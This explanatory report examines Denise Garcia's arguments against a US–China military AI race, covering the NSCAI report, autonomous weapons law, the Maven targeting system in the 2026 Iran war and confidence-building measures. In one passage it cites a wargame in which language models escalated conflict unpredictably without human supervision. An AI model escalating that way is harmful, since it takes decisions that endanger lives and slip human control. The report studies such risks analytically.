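# Denise Garcia's warnings against an AI cold war between the United States and China

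## Who is Denise Garcia, and what was the 2021 warning about?

Denise Garcia is a professor of political science and international affairs at Northeastern University in Boston. In the spring of 2021 she published two short pieces arguing that the United States should not race China to build artificial intelligence into its armed forces. The better known is "Stop the emerging AI cold war", a comment in the scientific journal Nature. Garcia uses "AI cold war" to mean a long military and technological rivalry like the one between the United States and the Soviet Union. She was responding to a March 2021 report in which the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an advisory body set up by Congress, urged the country to compete with China in AI and win.

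### A scholar of disarmament

Garcia comes from Brazil and earned her doctorate in international relations and international law in Geneva. According to *GC REAIM Commissioner*, a biography from the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, she spent three years at the World Peace Foundation at Harvard before joining Northeastern in 2006, and since 2007 she has taken students to Geneva every year for a month to study diplomacy. Her first two books, on small arms and disarmament diplomacy, are about how states come to accept new limits on weapons. She testified to the United Nations on autonomous weapons in 2016, according to *Denise Garcia*, a profile from the Boston public broadcaster GBH.

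From 2017 to 2022 she sat on the International Panel on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons, a group of experts with ties to Germany's foreign ministry. She later became a commissioner of the Global Commission on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (GC REAIM). The Dutch government launched the commission in 2023, and the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies ran its secretariat. It finished its work in September 2025 with a report advising governments. The report lists her alongside computer scientists such as Stuart Russell and Yi Zeng (GC REAIM, 2025).

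Garcia already had views on military policy when she read the NSCAI report, and she raised two earlier ideas again in 2021. Her Northeastern University faculty page, *Denise Garcia*, lists a Foreign Affairs article on killer robots, subtitled "Why the United States Should Ban Them", and a 2020 Nature piece that proposed moving military budgets to climate change and pandemics.

### The weapons and the law

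Many states share the definition of autonomous weapons used by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without further human action after a person activates it. Its sensors scan the surroundings, its software compares the signals with a "target profile" (a general description of the kind of thing to hit), and a match triggers the strike. The person who activated the weapon therefore does not choose the particular target, and may not know exactly when or where it will strike.

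This definition excludes a drone whose pilot watches a screen and chooses what to fire at, however much software the drone carries. It also excludes decision-support systems, which analyse data and recommend actions to commanders, who formally decide. The ICRC is concerned about these systems too but treats them as a separate case.

International humanitarian law governs conduct in war. In the Global Challenges Foundation's *Artificial Intelligence*, Garcia names its main principles as distinction, proportionality and precaution. Distinction requires a fighting force to tell civilians from combatants and to aim only at military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack that would do civilians more harm than the expected military gain can justify. Precaution requires the attacker to take what steps it can to spare civilians. Applying any of these principles takes judgement, because a man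 with a rifle may be a soldier, a farmer, or a soldier trying to surrender. The ICRC insists that the duties bind people, since only a weapon's users can obey or break the law.

This leads to the demand for meaningful human control, the proposed standard that people, not software, must decide on the use of force. Hardly anyone in the debate rejects it outright, partly because nobody has settled what it requires. ICRC's *Expert Meeting* (2021), a background paper, noted broad agreement among experts that "meaningful", "appropriate" or "effective" human control must remain, but "less clarity on the type and degree". Diplomats were still looking for a formula four years later. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* includes a paper on "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

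Suppose a commander approves the launch of a weapon that then circles over an area for an hour, looking for vehicles that fit its target profile. On one view, that approval is the human control. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* sets out a stricter view, in which human input at earlier stages cannot replace control during use. This view requires the operator to understand both the weapon and the place where it is operating, and may require the machine to run slowly enough for a person to step in. Limiting the types of target is another way to keep control. Much of the disagreement over the NSCAI report depends on which of these views one takes.

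States have argued about this at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts some kinds of arms. A formal group replaced informal meetings of experts in 2017, and the treaty's members adopted eleven guiding principles in 2019, according to *Timeline of LAWS in the CCW* from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The members have not adopted binding rules. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement, and in November 2026 they gave themselves two more years of talks, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

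### The commission and its report

Congress created the NSCAI through the defence authorisation act for 2019. NSCAI's *The Final Report* describes its mandate as recommending ways to advance AI to meet the country's security and defence needs. Under its charter, the commissioners also had to consider how the United States could "maintain a technological advantage". The competitive framing Garcia objected to was therefore in the commission's instructions from the start.

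Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the commission, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, which opened the report, they complained that Americans had not yet grasped how deeply AI would change their economy and security. The other members included Safra Catz of Oracle, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Andy Jassy of Amazon. Commissioners served in a personal capacity, but BBC's *Biden urged to back AI weapons to counter China and Russia threats* reported that many of their employers had bid for government AI contracts, including a $10 billion Pentagon deal. All 15 members voted for the 750-page report on 1 March 2021.

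The commissioners' report treats China as the main rival. "China possesses the might, talent, and ambition to surpass the United States", they wrote in a passage quoted in Axios' *China will dominate AI unless U.S. invests more, commission warns* (2021), and they thought this could happen within ten years. Military commanders had told them that American forces might lose their technical superiority if China adopted AI faster and, for instance, sent swarms of drones against the US Navy. The commissioners' answer was to use more AI, because "defending against AI-capable adversaries without employing AI is an invitation to disaster".

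The commission also wanted the government to double its non-defence spending on AI research, to $32 billion a year by 2026, and to keep the United States at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking, partly through export controls on the machines that print the most advanced chips. But it believed the country could compete without ending joint research or cutting off all trade in technology, Jodi Xu Klein reported for the South China Morning Post.

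NSCAI summarises its chapter on autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*. The commission judges that armed forces can use well-designed and well-tested autonomous weapons "in ways which are consistent with IHL" (international humanitarian law), so long as a human commander or operator authorises the use. It considers the Pentagon's existing procedures good enough to ensure that American autonomous weapons are safe, reliable and lawful, but sees "little evidence that U.S. competitors have equivalent rigorous procedures". It "does not support a global prohibition" of these weapons.

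The first judgment depends on authorisation, the looser of the two views of human control. It settles little for someone who holds the stricter view, because it leaves open what happens between the order and the strike. The commissioners gave distrust of Russia and China as a main reason for rejecting a ban.

They did not think the weapons harmless, however. Unchecked use around the world, they wrote, could lead to "unintended conflict escalation and crisis instability", and they made five recommendations to the US government for reducing that risk:

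1. State publicly that only human beings can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and press Russia and China to make the same promise. The commissioners admitted that nobody could verify such promises. They reasoned that a country confident that its rivals had not automated their launch systems would feel less need to automate its own.
2. Discuss AI and the stability of crises in the existing security dialogue with Russia, and start an equivalent one with China. By the commission's account China had resisted such a dialogue for nearly a decade but had lately shown more interest. The talks might in time produce confidence-building measures, meaning steps such as notification or regular contact that make war by mistake less likely.
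3. Agree with allies on standards for developing, testing and using the weapons. In the same passage the commissioners wanted allies to hear that joining a treaty ban could make it harder for their forces to fight alongside American ones.
4. Look for technical ways to check compliance with future arms control agreements, which the commission considered impossible to verify with the technology of the day.
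5. Pay for research into stopping the weapons from spreading, for example through built-in features that keep unauthorised people from operating or reprogramming them.

Several of these ideas came from people who would normally criticize the commission. In *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, Michael Klare (2021) describes a November 2020 meeting at which arms control experts told the commission's representatives that heavy reliance on AI in command systems could make a crisis move too fast for people to understand, and possibly lead to the early use of nuclear weapons. The experts asked for human control over every nuclear decision, automated "tripwires" that would block escalation without human approval, and talks with Russia and China. Klare judges that the commission took up all of these requests in one form or another, so its report is more than a call to race.

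### The objections, and Garcia's two replies

Criticism began while the report was still a draft. In January 2021 Mary Wareham, coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a treaty against autonomous weapons, told Reuters that the commission's focus on matching Chinese and Russian investment "only serves to encourage arms races". The Reuters article, *U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons* (Dastin and Dave, 2021), added that the recommendations would not be binding. When the final report came out, the campaign's spokesman, Noel Sharkey, called it "shocking and frightening" and predicted grave violations of international law.

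Klare, working largely from the January draft, saw "a distinct Cold War character" in it. The Cold War comparison was in print some weeks before Garcia made it, and the commissioners had invited it by asking Congress for a second National Defense Education Act, modelled on the law passed after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957. The Nation's *National Security AI Commission Recommends Ramping Up a Military Tech Race* highlighted that proposal and the old claim of a weapons "gap", now with China in place of the Soviet Union.

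Other critics had different complaints. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a Washington group, welcomed proposals such as risk assessments and an independent auditor for government AI, but faulted the commission for giving Congress no substantive limits to enact (*AI Commission Report Recommends Key Safeguards, But No Binding Limits*, 2021). Hendrix (2021) interviewed the anthropologist Lucy Suchman that April in *AI and National Security*. Suchman had written about six premises that she thought the commission never examined.

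Garcia first replied on 29 March 2021, four weeks after the commission's vote, in *Artificial Intelligence Wars*, an essay for the Toda Peace Institute. Garcia (2021) wrote that the commission had "missed its chance" and had used its platform "to broadcast an outdated story line". She acknowledged that the commission also wanted countries to race together towards benefits such as vaccines, but she thought its recommendations could set off an AI arms race that would make nobody safer. She asked President Biden to listen instead to the thousands of AI researchers who had called in 2015 for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control.

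In an essay of about a page, Garcia criticizes the commission's picture of the world. She does not go through the four judgments or mention the proposed nuclear pledge or the talks with China, two measures that she might have been expected to welcome, given her aims. This makes the essay weaker as a review of the report than as a protest against its premise, though most of the report rested on that premise.

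The Nature comment followed in May and made much the same argument as the essay, with some of the same phrasing. The essay ends by saying that this is no time to open a path to "worldwide confrontation", and the comment warned against hastening towards it. *Military AI*, the university's report on her later book in Northeastern Global News, sums up her case against the commission as the charge that it had "resurrected" Cold War thinking.

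Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, published an early account of the comment in a short story filed from London under the headline "Emerging AI Cold War destabilizing: British media". The text appeared in Nepal News' *Emerging AI Cold War destabilizing* (2021) on 13 May and in China Daily's *Emerging AI Cold War destabilizing* (2021) the next day. Xinhua did not name Garcia and credited the argument to the journal ("Nature argued"), so a reader would have taken one Boston professor's opinion for the view of a British scientific institution.

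Xinhua repeated her charge that the commission had revived disastrous Cold War ideas. It quoted her claim that "enhancing AI war-fighting capacity will decrease security", and her complaint that militarisation draws money and attention away from dangers such as extreme weather. It gave half a sentence to her call for ethics and global cooperation. It mentioned China once, as a country with which the commission wanted the United States to remain competitive, and said nothing about China's own work on military AI.

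## Why does Garcia think an AI arms race would make countries less safe?

Garcia's central claim is that a country that builds AI into its armed forces to become safer will end up less safe. In 2021 she supported this with the history of the Cold War, the harm of neglecting other dangers, and a moral objection to machines that kill. Those arguments better explain why she opposes an arms race than how one would lead to war, which she addressed in later work.

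### The case in 2021

Garcia begins her March 2021 essay with the Cold War, when, she writes, the idea of racing against adversaries led to "the accumulation of 70,000 highly costly and unusable nuclear weapons". Governments later deactivated and destroyed most of them, leaving 13,410. The nuclear powers' decision to give up four warheads in five is good evidence that the buildup was wasteful, but weaker evidence that it made anyone less safe. A believer in nuclear deterrence would reply that the weapons prevented war without being used. Garcia credits the absence of a third world war to the legal order that the United States began building in 1945, and the number of warheads doesn't show which explanation is right.

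Garcia also argues that whatever money and attention governments put into new weapons, they take away from preventing pandemics and climate disasters. She cites the pandemic, which cost the world economy $10 trillion in 2020–21, and the 704 climate disasters the United States had suffered since 1990, more than any other country, which displaced almost a million people. Neither figure measures the cost of military AI. The $10 trillion shows how much damage a non-military danger can do, but not that a smaller defence budget would have prevented it. The 704 disasters vary widely in size, and a large country with good records will log a lot of them.

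Earlier that month, Garcia's *You Can't Bomb the Virus!* (2021) had made a more direct comparison. The United States was spending $35.1 billion a year on its nuclear forces, by an anti-nuclear campaign's estimate, and the same money would pay for 300,000 intensive-care beds, 35,000 ventilators, 150,000 nurses and 75,000 doctors. This is an argument against nuclear weapons, though, and American military research on AI cost about a seventh as much in 2020, by an estimate discussed below. The argument works well against military spending as a whole, which Garcia put at almost $2 trillion worldwide in 2019, but rather badly against AI in particular. She might answer that talent is the scarce resource, since she also wants the world's "intellectual firepower" to go elsewhere, but she gives no figures for that.

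Garcia takes her objection to machines that decide to kill from a pledge that AI researchers wrote after their 2015 open letter. By March 2021, 247 organisations and 3,253 individuals had signed it. The researchers argue that a machine that takes a life is not culpable. They also make the practical argument that a race for such weapons would destabilise international security and give governments a powerful instrument of oppression. The signatures show that many people who know the technology reject this use of it, but they are not a survey of the field, and knowing how to build AI does not make someone an expert on deterrence. The moral argument does not depend on how many people signed. It is an argument against the weapons themselves, and would apply even if only one country built them.

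### From a race to a war

Garcia gives most of the missing explanation in a chapter on military decision-making for the Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (Garcia, 2026). The chapter mainly concerns decision-support systems. She grants that they may bring faster responses and fewer casualties, but she worries that the commander's formal decision will come to mean very little.

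When one army can process information and coordinate its forces faster, its adversaries fear falling behind and develop similar systems, which they may put into service before testing them properly. The faster pace then leaves commanders less time to think, and in a crisis they may act on the software's recommendation rather than wait for a detailed analysis.

That matters more because the recommendations can be unreliable. A machine-learning system learns from data instead of following explicit rules, and it can produce unpredictable results in situations its training data did not cover. Wars produce many such situations, and an enemy can create more by feeding the system false inputs. Even if a system did well in testing, its users may be unable to see how it reached its answer.

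Secrecy makes the fear worse. Governments hide what their military AI can do, so their rivals, unable to judge the threat, assume the worst.

Garcia considers the use of AI in nuclear command the gravest risk. It could produce false alarms in early-warning systems and give hackers new ways in. It could also make a government less confident that it could retaliate after a nuclear attack (a "second strike"), which would give it a reason to fire first.

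Garcia describes a nuclear crisis only in general terms, as one in which leaders feel compelled to authorise a response before they understand what is happening. To show how this could happen, this report uses an invented case in which two nuclear-armed states, A and B, have warships near a disputed island.

1. Both have rushed decision-support systems into their headquarters, each believing that the other was ahead. Neither knows what the other's system can do.
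2. B moves missile launchers at night as part of an exercise. A's software has seen few such movements in its training data and classifies this one as preparation for an attack.
3. The software recommends sending A's bombers and submarines to safer positions. A's commander has doubts, but checking would take an hour and the software estimates that B could strike within twenty minutes. The commander gives the order.
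4. B's software detects the movement almost at once and rates an attack by A as likely.
5. B's leaders now fear losing their nuclear forces on the ground, and have a few minutes to decide whether to use them.

Nobody in this story wants a war, and each order looks defensible to the person who gives it. An hour's delay at the third step would probably have prevented the rest. But several things have to go wrong: the software misreads an exercise, nobody telephones the other side, and two sets of leaders trust the software over their own doubts. Garcia does not estimate how likely any of this is, and there is little evidence available. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, a December 2025 paper by a Harvard study group, cites a wargame in which language models escalated unpredictably when no human supervised them. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, and the wargame does not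 test Garcia's main fear, that human supervisors will defer to the machine.

### Is it an arms race?

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, thinks "arms race" is the wrong name for this competition. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre (2021) uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition. In an arms race, two or more states of roughly comparable strength, whose foreign and defence policies are closely linked, increase their military spending at abnormal rates because of their rivalry and not for domestic reasons. Wallace took 4 to 5% a year, after inflation, as the normal rate of growth. In an arms race, the rate exceeds 10% and may reach 20 or 25%.

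Scharre accepts that the United States and China arguably meet the other conditions, but says they don't meet the one on spending. He cites a Bloomberg Government estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of its budget of over $700 billion.

This argument has a gap because Wallace's threshold is a rate of growth, while 0.7% is a share. A small budget can grow quickly, and this one apparently did. The Belfer Center paper puts the world's military spending on AI at $4.6 billion in 2022 and $9.2 billion in 2023, with a forecast of $38.8 billion for 2028. Those figures imply growth of 100% in the first year and a forecast average of about 33% a year after that. If Wallace's threshold applied to AI budgets alone, the world would have passed it easily.

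Wallace, however, was writing about total military spending, which the doubling barely changes. The extra $4.6 billion is about 0.2% of Garcia's total of nearly $2 trillion for 2019. For AI to raise the growth of world military spending from 5% to 10%, governments would have had to spend about $100 billion more on it in a single year, more than twenty times the actual increase. Even the forecast for 2028 is less than 2% of the 2019 total. Military spending has risen since 2019, so the true shares are even smaller.

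All of these numbers are uncertain. The Belfer group took its figures from *Militarizing AI*, a commentary that Simpson, Paquette and colleagues wrote for a Canadian think tank, and the commentary presents them as estimates. It also puts American military spending on AI at close to $2 billion a year, with China's thought to be comparable, plus $1.7–3.5 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems. Researchers at the Brookings Institution counted contracts instead, according to Time, and found that the Pentagon's commitments on AI rose from $190 million to $557 million in the year to August 2023. The American figure therefore ranges from about half a billion dollars to five billion, depending on the year and what is counted. Scharre points out that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, so nobody can count it the way they count ships.

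Still, even after any plausible correction, these sums would not amount to an arms race in Wallace's sense. That weakens the two parts of Garcia's case that depend on scale. Her comparison with 70,000 warheads suggests a huge and ruinous build-up, and her complaint about diverted money holds only if there is one.

### What remains without the label

Scharre still sees risk in the competition, which he calls a security dilemma, a situation in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure. The others respond, and both sides may end up worse off than when they started. His example is poison gas. Fears about French research helped persuade Germany to develop chemical weapons, which added to the suffering of soldiers on both sides and gave neither a significant advantage.

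With AI, both sides could lose control over the pace of fighting. Robert Work, later the NSCAI's vice chair, asked in 2016 how the United States would respond if its rivals' machines made decisions faster, "even if they're bad". Any country in that position is tempted to automate more. Scharre compares this with the stock market, where automated trading has contributed to sudden crashes. Regulators there have installed "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices move too fast, but two hostile armies have no regulator to do the same. Scharre rejects Garcia's vocabulary, but his argument is very close to hers about decision times.

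He also fears a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which armed forces skip tests to get AI into service before their rivals. The Pentagon has taken such shortcuts before. Under time pressure, the developers of the V-22 Osprey aircraft carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic hazard, and in April 2000 that hazard caused a crash that killed 19 people. This is only indirect evidence about arms races, because the programme's manager blamed a funding deadline rather than a foreign competitor.

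Scharre therefore advises governments to avoid messages that might encourage shortcuts, "such as claims of an 'AI arms race'". He has in mind officials who want the Pentagon to move faster, but his advice applies to Garcia too. Anyone who speaks of an emerging AI cold war tells defence planners that a contest has begun, even while urging them to stay out of it. Such talk could plausibly lead to less testing, but Scharre offers no case in which this happened with AI.

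Garcia and Scharre disagree more seriously about what to do. Scharre wants the United States to compete while managing the risks, and he praises the NSCAI for devoting a chapter to them. He also draws on the political scientist Charles Glaser, who argues that arming can be rational even when a rival will arm in response. Garcia wrote that another arms race "will bring security to no-one". If Glaser is right, she cannot assume this is true of every military competition and has to show that it is true of AI. Her later points about speed and nuclear command are her strongest support for this.

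The words "cold war" also imply two sides. In *Is There an AI Cold War?* (2021), Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist, and Helena Malikova, an official in the European Commission's competition department, doubted that there were only two. They looked at companies that had registered at least two international patents in one category of AI during 2019, and compared the patents and stock market value of those in the United States, China, the European Economic Area and the rest of the world. Europe held about as many patents as China. The rest of the world had more patents and a higher market value than Europe and China combined, and the United States had more than the other three groups combined.

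This looks more like a world with one dominant power than one with many, and certainly not like one with two equal camps. Other measures favour China, including an Australian tracker cited by Simpson and colleagues that puts it ahead in 57 of 64 critical technologies, AI among them. Bryson and Malikova acknowledge that they have not disproved a new cold war. They were answering people who used the idea to argue against European regulation of technology companies, in discussions that mostly left out military uses, and their measures cannot detect a country's capacity for cyberattack. More recent work on defence supports their doubt about a two-sided contest. Chatham House (2026) found that investment in AI with both civilian and military uses was accelerating around the world, and thinks that a more fragmented world with several centres of power may emerge.

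Garcia's causal argument depends little on the number of sides. A security dilemma requires only two governments that fear each other, and every additional competitor creates more such pairs. Without the terms "arms race" and "cold war", she could still make her moral objection to machines that kill and warn of all five dangers in her 2026 chapter. But the nuclear comparison would lose much of its force, and her complaint about diverted money would be about defence budgets in general.

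### The Pentagon and the Iran war

American officials have since adopted the language that Scharre warned against. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, announced a strategy to "accelerate America's military AI dominance" and create an "'AI-first' warfighting force". The announcement is evidence that the Pentagon wants to race, but not that anyone has skipped a test. Peter Quaranto quotes Hegseth in an essay for the Kroc Institute at the University of Notre Dame, and doubts that an unrestrained race will make anyone safer.

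The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 provides more direct evidence on only one part of Garcia's argument, the effects of a large military relying on a decision-support system in combat. The war cannot show whether rivals drive each other into danger, because Iran was not competing with the United States for leadership in AI.

That system is the Maven Smart System, made by the company Palantir. Klare (2026) writes in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that it combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture, identifies targets, and recommends which unit should strike them and with what weapon. By the White House's count, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, about 340 a day. Human officers are supposed to review every target. Klare describes a fear of "automation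 bias", the habit of trusting a machine's answer without checking it, which could turn the review into a formality.

It is unclear whether Maven makes targeting more accurate. The Belfer Center group thinks AI could reduce mistaken identifications and unintended harm to civilians. Air Force Times cites Pentagon data, published in 2024, in which human analysts identified objects correctly 84% of the time and Maven did so about 60% of the time, or less than 30% in bad conditions. Palantir has been improving the system for years, so those rates may be out of date. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) examined early American use of military AI in Somalia and found that civilian harm increased, with no evidence that the technology reduced it. The timing does not prove that the software caused the increase.

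The worst known error came on the first day of the war, when American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, 123 of them children, and other counts exceed 170. The building had once belonged to a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. According to Just Security's legal analysis *When Intelligence Fails*, a fence had separated the school from the base by 2016 and satellite images showed its playgrounds, but the Defense Intelligence Agency still listed it as a military site. Officers reportedly drew up the coordinates from that old entry without checking it.

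Most accounts agree about the outdated record but disagree about how much the software contributed. Officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which they blamed on "human error in wartime". GZERO Media observes that people tend to blame AI even without evidence that anyone used it. In July, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had contained repeated warnings to re-check old intelligence, and that officials had bypassed these warnings for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

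Bloomberg's sources, who had taken part in the military's internal review, described a larger role for Maven. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), they said that Maven had recommended the school as a target and that some staff at the US command responsible for the war had trusted its recommendations too much. Work on target lists took minutes, compared with hours in earlier conflicts. Specialists in preventing civilian harm never assessed the site, which Bloomberg linked partly to staff cuts. None of these sources said that the software ordered the attack. The Pentagon could settle some of this by publishing its findings, but it had not done so by late October.

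Outdated records can get people killed even without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, reportedly because of an outdated map. Better software might even have saved the school. Investigators found that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but the note went unseen because two systems were not connected, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised by The Decoder. But if Bloomberg's sources are right, Maven made an old mistake seem more credible and left people less time to catch it, much as Garcia feared. The officers' approval did not help, because nobody had checked the record they were relying on. In September 2026 witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The NSCAI had made that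 approval its main condition for using autonomous weapons lawfully.

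## What should Washington and Beijing do instead, and would it work?

Garcia wants the United States and China to keep people in charge of their weapons and to tell each other more about what they are building. She has set out her remedies bit by bit, and the March 2021 essay contains few beyond her appeal to President Biden to listen to the researchers who want a ban. It addresses Washington and does not examine China's military AI programme, so it offers little to readers who worry mainly about that programme.

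By 2023, according to Northeastern Global News, Garcia also wanted the United States to keep pushing for smaller nuclear arsenals and to develop standards that keep humans firmly in control of military decisions. She called for "commonly agreed rules on the use of AI in the military", including treaties and bans on specific technologies.

Garcia gives her fullest list of proposals in the 2026 chapter. She asks for confidence-building measures, transparency, legal accountability, technical safeguards and oversight that includes people outside government. She also wants permanent institutions where countries can share lessons from high-stakes military uses of AI, and she wants designers to build in legal and ethical compliance from the start. She does not say who would staff the institutions or what powers they would have.

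Smaller arsenals would limit the damage of a nuclear war, but a government with few warheads has more reason to fear losing them all in a surprise attack. Garcia already worries that AI will weaken governments' confidence that they could retaliate after a nuclear attack, so cuts would need to come with some reassurance about what the other side's AI can do.

### How confidence-building measures work

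Confidence-building measures assume only that two hostile governments may both want to avoid a war that neither has chosen. Unlike arms control, they need not require either side to give up weapons. In June 1963, less than a year after the Cuban Missile Crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline between their leaders. In 1972 they signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement, which restricted dangerous manoeuvres and harassment between their navies and set up regular consultations.

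Paul Scharre and the political scientist Michael Horowitz adapted the idea to AI in CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), which appeared seven weeks before the NSCAI's final vote. They present their measures as ideas to study and openly acknowledge the drawbacks.

One option is an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems. Suppose American and Chinese drone boats patrol the same strait. The two governments could agree not to let their boats fire first, to give notice before sending them into disputed waters, and to keep a line open between their militaries for questions. Each would learn roughly where the other's boats operate and how they are supposed to behave, but nothing about their code or how well they fight. Outsiders can see whether a boat opens fire without seeing its programming.

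The weakness is that a boat's good behaviour in peacetime is little evidence of how it would behave in a war. States also abandon rules when following them becomes too dangerous. The old law of naval warfare in effect required submarines to surface before attacking merchant ships, which exposed them to attack. In the First World War, the rule gave way to unrestricted submarine warfare.

Governments could also publish how they test military AI. A rival would learn how an armed force decides that a system is ready for use, but not what the system can do. The United States already does something similar with legal reviews of new weapons. It encourages other countries to carry them out but does not share its own reviews of particular weapons. If China copied good American testing practice, its weapons would have fewer accidents, but they would also be more effective against American forces. Horowitz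 and Scharre leave open whether accidents or more effective Chinese weapons are the greater danger.

A promise of human control over nuclear launches would reveal even less, since it describes a policy rather than the systems behind it. It would rule out a "dead hand", a system that retaliates automatically if an attack kills the country's leaders. The Soviet Union reportedly built a partly automated one, called Perimeter. A government that fears such an attack might refuse to sign, or sign and cheat. Horowitz and Scharre think cheating would do the other signatories little harm, because most states would sign only if they already kept humans in control of launches. By the same reasoning, the promise would change little.

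Such measures have a mixed record. The United States and China signed agreements in 1998 and 2014 to avoid clashes at sea and in the air, but incidents continued. India and China fought on their Himalayan border in 2020 despite several agreements meant to prevent it. But their troops mostly avoided using firearms, as those agreements required, which probably reduced the number of deaths.

### Would anyone keep the promises?

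The NSCAI objects mainly to a binding treaty. The commissioners argued that it would deprive the United States and its allies of useful weapons, while commitments from Russia or China "likely would be empty ones", as quoted by Klare. In the draft, they added that a ban would probably "run counter to U.S. strategic interests", according to Information Age's *US urged to ignore AI weapons ban*.

Horowitz and Scharre think democracies are more likely to keep the agreements they sign, partly because their bureaucracies check compliance. If so, a treaty that nobody can enforce would mostly disadvantage the more law-abiding side.

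At present, nobody could enforce this one. An inspector can count missiles, but a drone that waits for a person's approval may look exactly like one that doesn't, and its owner can change the software after the inspection. NSCAI expected that binding limits on military AI would need effective verification, so it wanted the Defense and Energy departments to develop tools that could show a rival that a weapon works as intended without revealing its secrets.

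The argument about verification is stronger than the one about Russian and Chinese intentions. The commissioners' doubts about those countries' procedures justify caution, but don't show that either country would break a treaty. Still, if nobody can detect cheating, it hardly matters to a defence planner whether the other side is likely to cheat or merely able to.

### A worked example

A simple example, which is not Garcia's, shows when two states race even though both would prefer restraint. In it, states A and B each decide whether to hold back their military AI until it is well tested or race it into service. The table gives each outcome's value to the two states, with A's number first. The numbers are invented, and higher is better.

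| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both states like mutual restraint best, and it is worth 4 to each. Holding back while the other races is the worst outcome, worth 0, so A's choice depends on how far it trusts B. Racing is worth 3 to A if B holds back and 2 if B races too. Suppose A thinks there is a 60% chance that B will hold back. Holding back is then worth 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 to A on average, and racing is worth (0.6 × 3) + (0.4 × 2) = 2.6, so A races. B reasons the same way, and each ends up with 2 instead of 4. Holding back is the better choice for A only if it thinks the chance that B will hold back is above two-thirds.

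Suppose A can observe some of B's tests, and B passes this check 90% of the time if it is holding back and 30% of the time if it is racing. When B passes, A's confidence that B is holding back rises from 60% to about 82%, which is enough for A to hold back. If B gets the same reassurance about A, both hold back. With these numbers, even a weaker check would work, as long as a racing state would fail it at least about a third of the time.

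A promise alone does not help, because a state that is racing would make it just as readily. Information can also make things worse, since A's confidence drops to about 18% if B fails the check. Garcia is right that secrecy feeds worst-case assumptions, but the truth can also be alarming. In January 2026 the Pentagon openly said it wanted to dominate military AI, which is unlikely to have reassured Beijing.

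The result changes if racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, say because the new weapons would win a war. Each state then does better by racing, whatever the other does. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and trust cannot solve it, because a state that is certain its rival will hold back still gains by racing. A good chance of catching cheating early can solve it. If A cheats and B finds out in time to race as well, A gets 2 instead of 5, so cheating is worse on average than restraint once the chance of detection exceeds one in three. The commission put that chance at roughly zero for weapons whose important features are in their software.

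These two cases help to explain why the commission dismissed Russian and Chinese promises about autonomous weapons, yet wanted promises about nuclear launches that it admitted nobody could verify. A country gains little by being the only one with an automated launch system, but it might gain a great deal by being the only one with drone swarms that can sink a fleet. The commission called the nuclear case "a classic prisoner's dilemma", but it reasoned that confidence in a rival's restraint encourages restraint, which fits the table above better.

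### Garcia's best reply

Garcia's best reply is to dispute the payoff of 5 for racing alone. If military AI is as unreliable as she argues in the 2026 chapter, it endangers the side that rushes it into service. Horowitz and Scharre offer a historical parallel in Germany, which during the Second World War diverted money from proven weapons to jet engines, ballistic missiles and helicopters, none of which matured until after the war. If racing alone brings so little, there is no prisoner's dilemma, and modest reassurance may be enough.

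The United States could therefore also adopt much of her list without trusting China. Thorough testing, clear legal responsibility and real human control would be worth having even if Beijing did none of these things. Horowitz and Scharre similarly argue that a country that wants strict human control over its nuclear weapons for its own reasons need not wait until it can verify that other countries have it too.

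This is a good argument against haste, but it gets weaker as the technology improves. Many defence planners will see Maven's part in the Iran war as a reason to want such a system, despite Minab. If the weapons work, Garcia needs a treaty that can detect and punish cheating. She seems aware of this, since she complains that countries face no penalty for ignoring today's voluntary principles. But she offers no method of verification, and the commission's objection to a binding ban still stands.

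### How far apart are they?

On several points Garcia and the commission are closer than her criticism suggests.

| | Garcia | NSCAI |
|---|---|---|
| Binding ban | Wants treaties and bans on specific technologies | Rejects a global ban on autonomous weapons |
| Pace of adoption | Fears that armed forces are adopting AI faster than anyone can govern it | Wants faster adoption, so that rivals do not get ahead |
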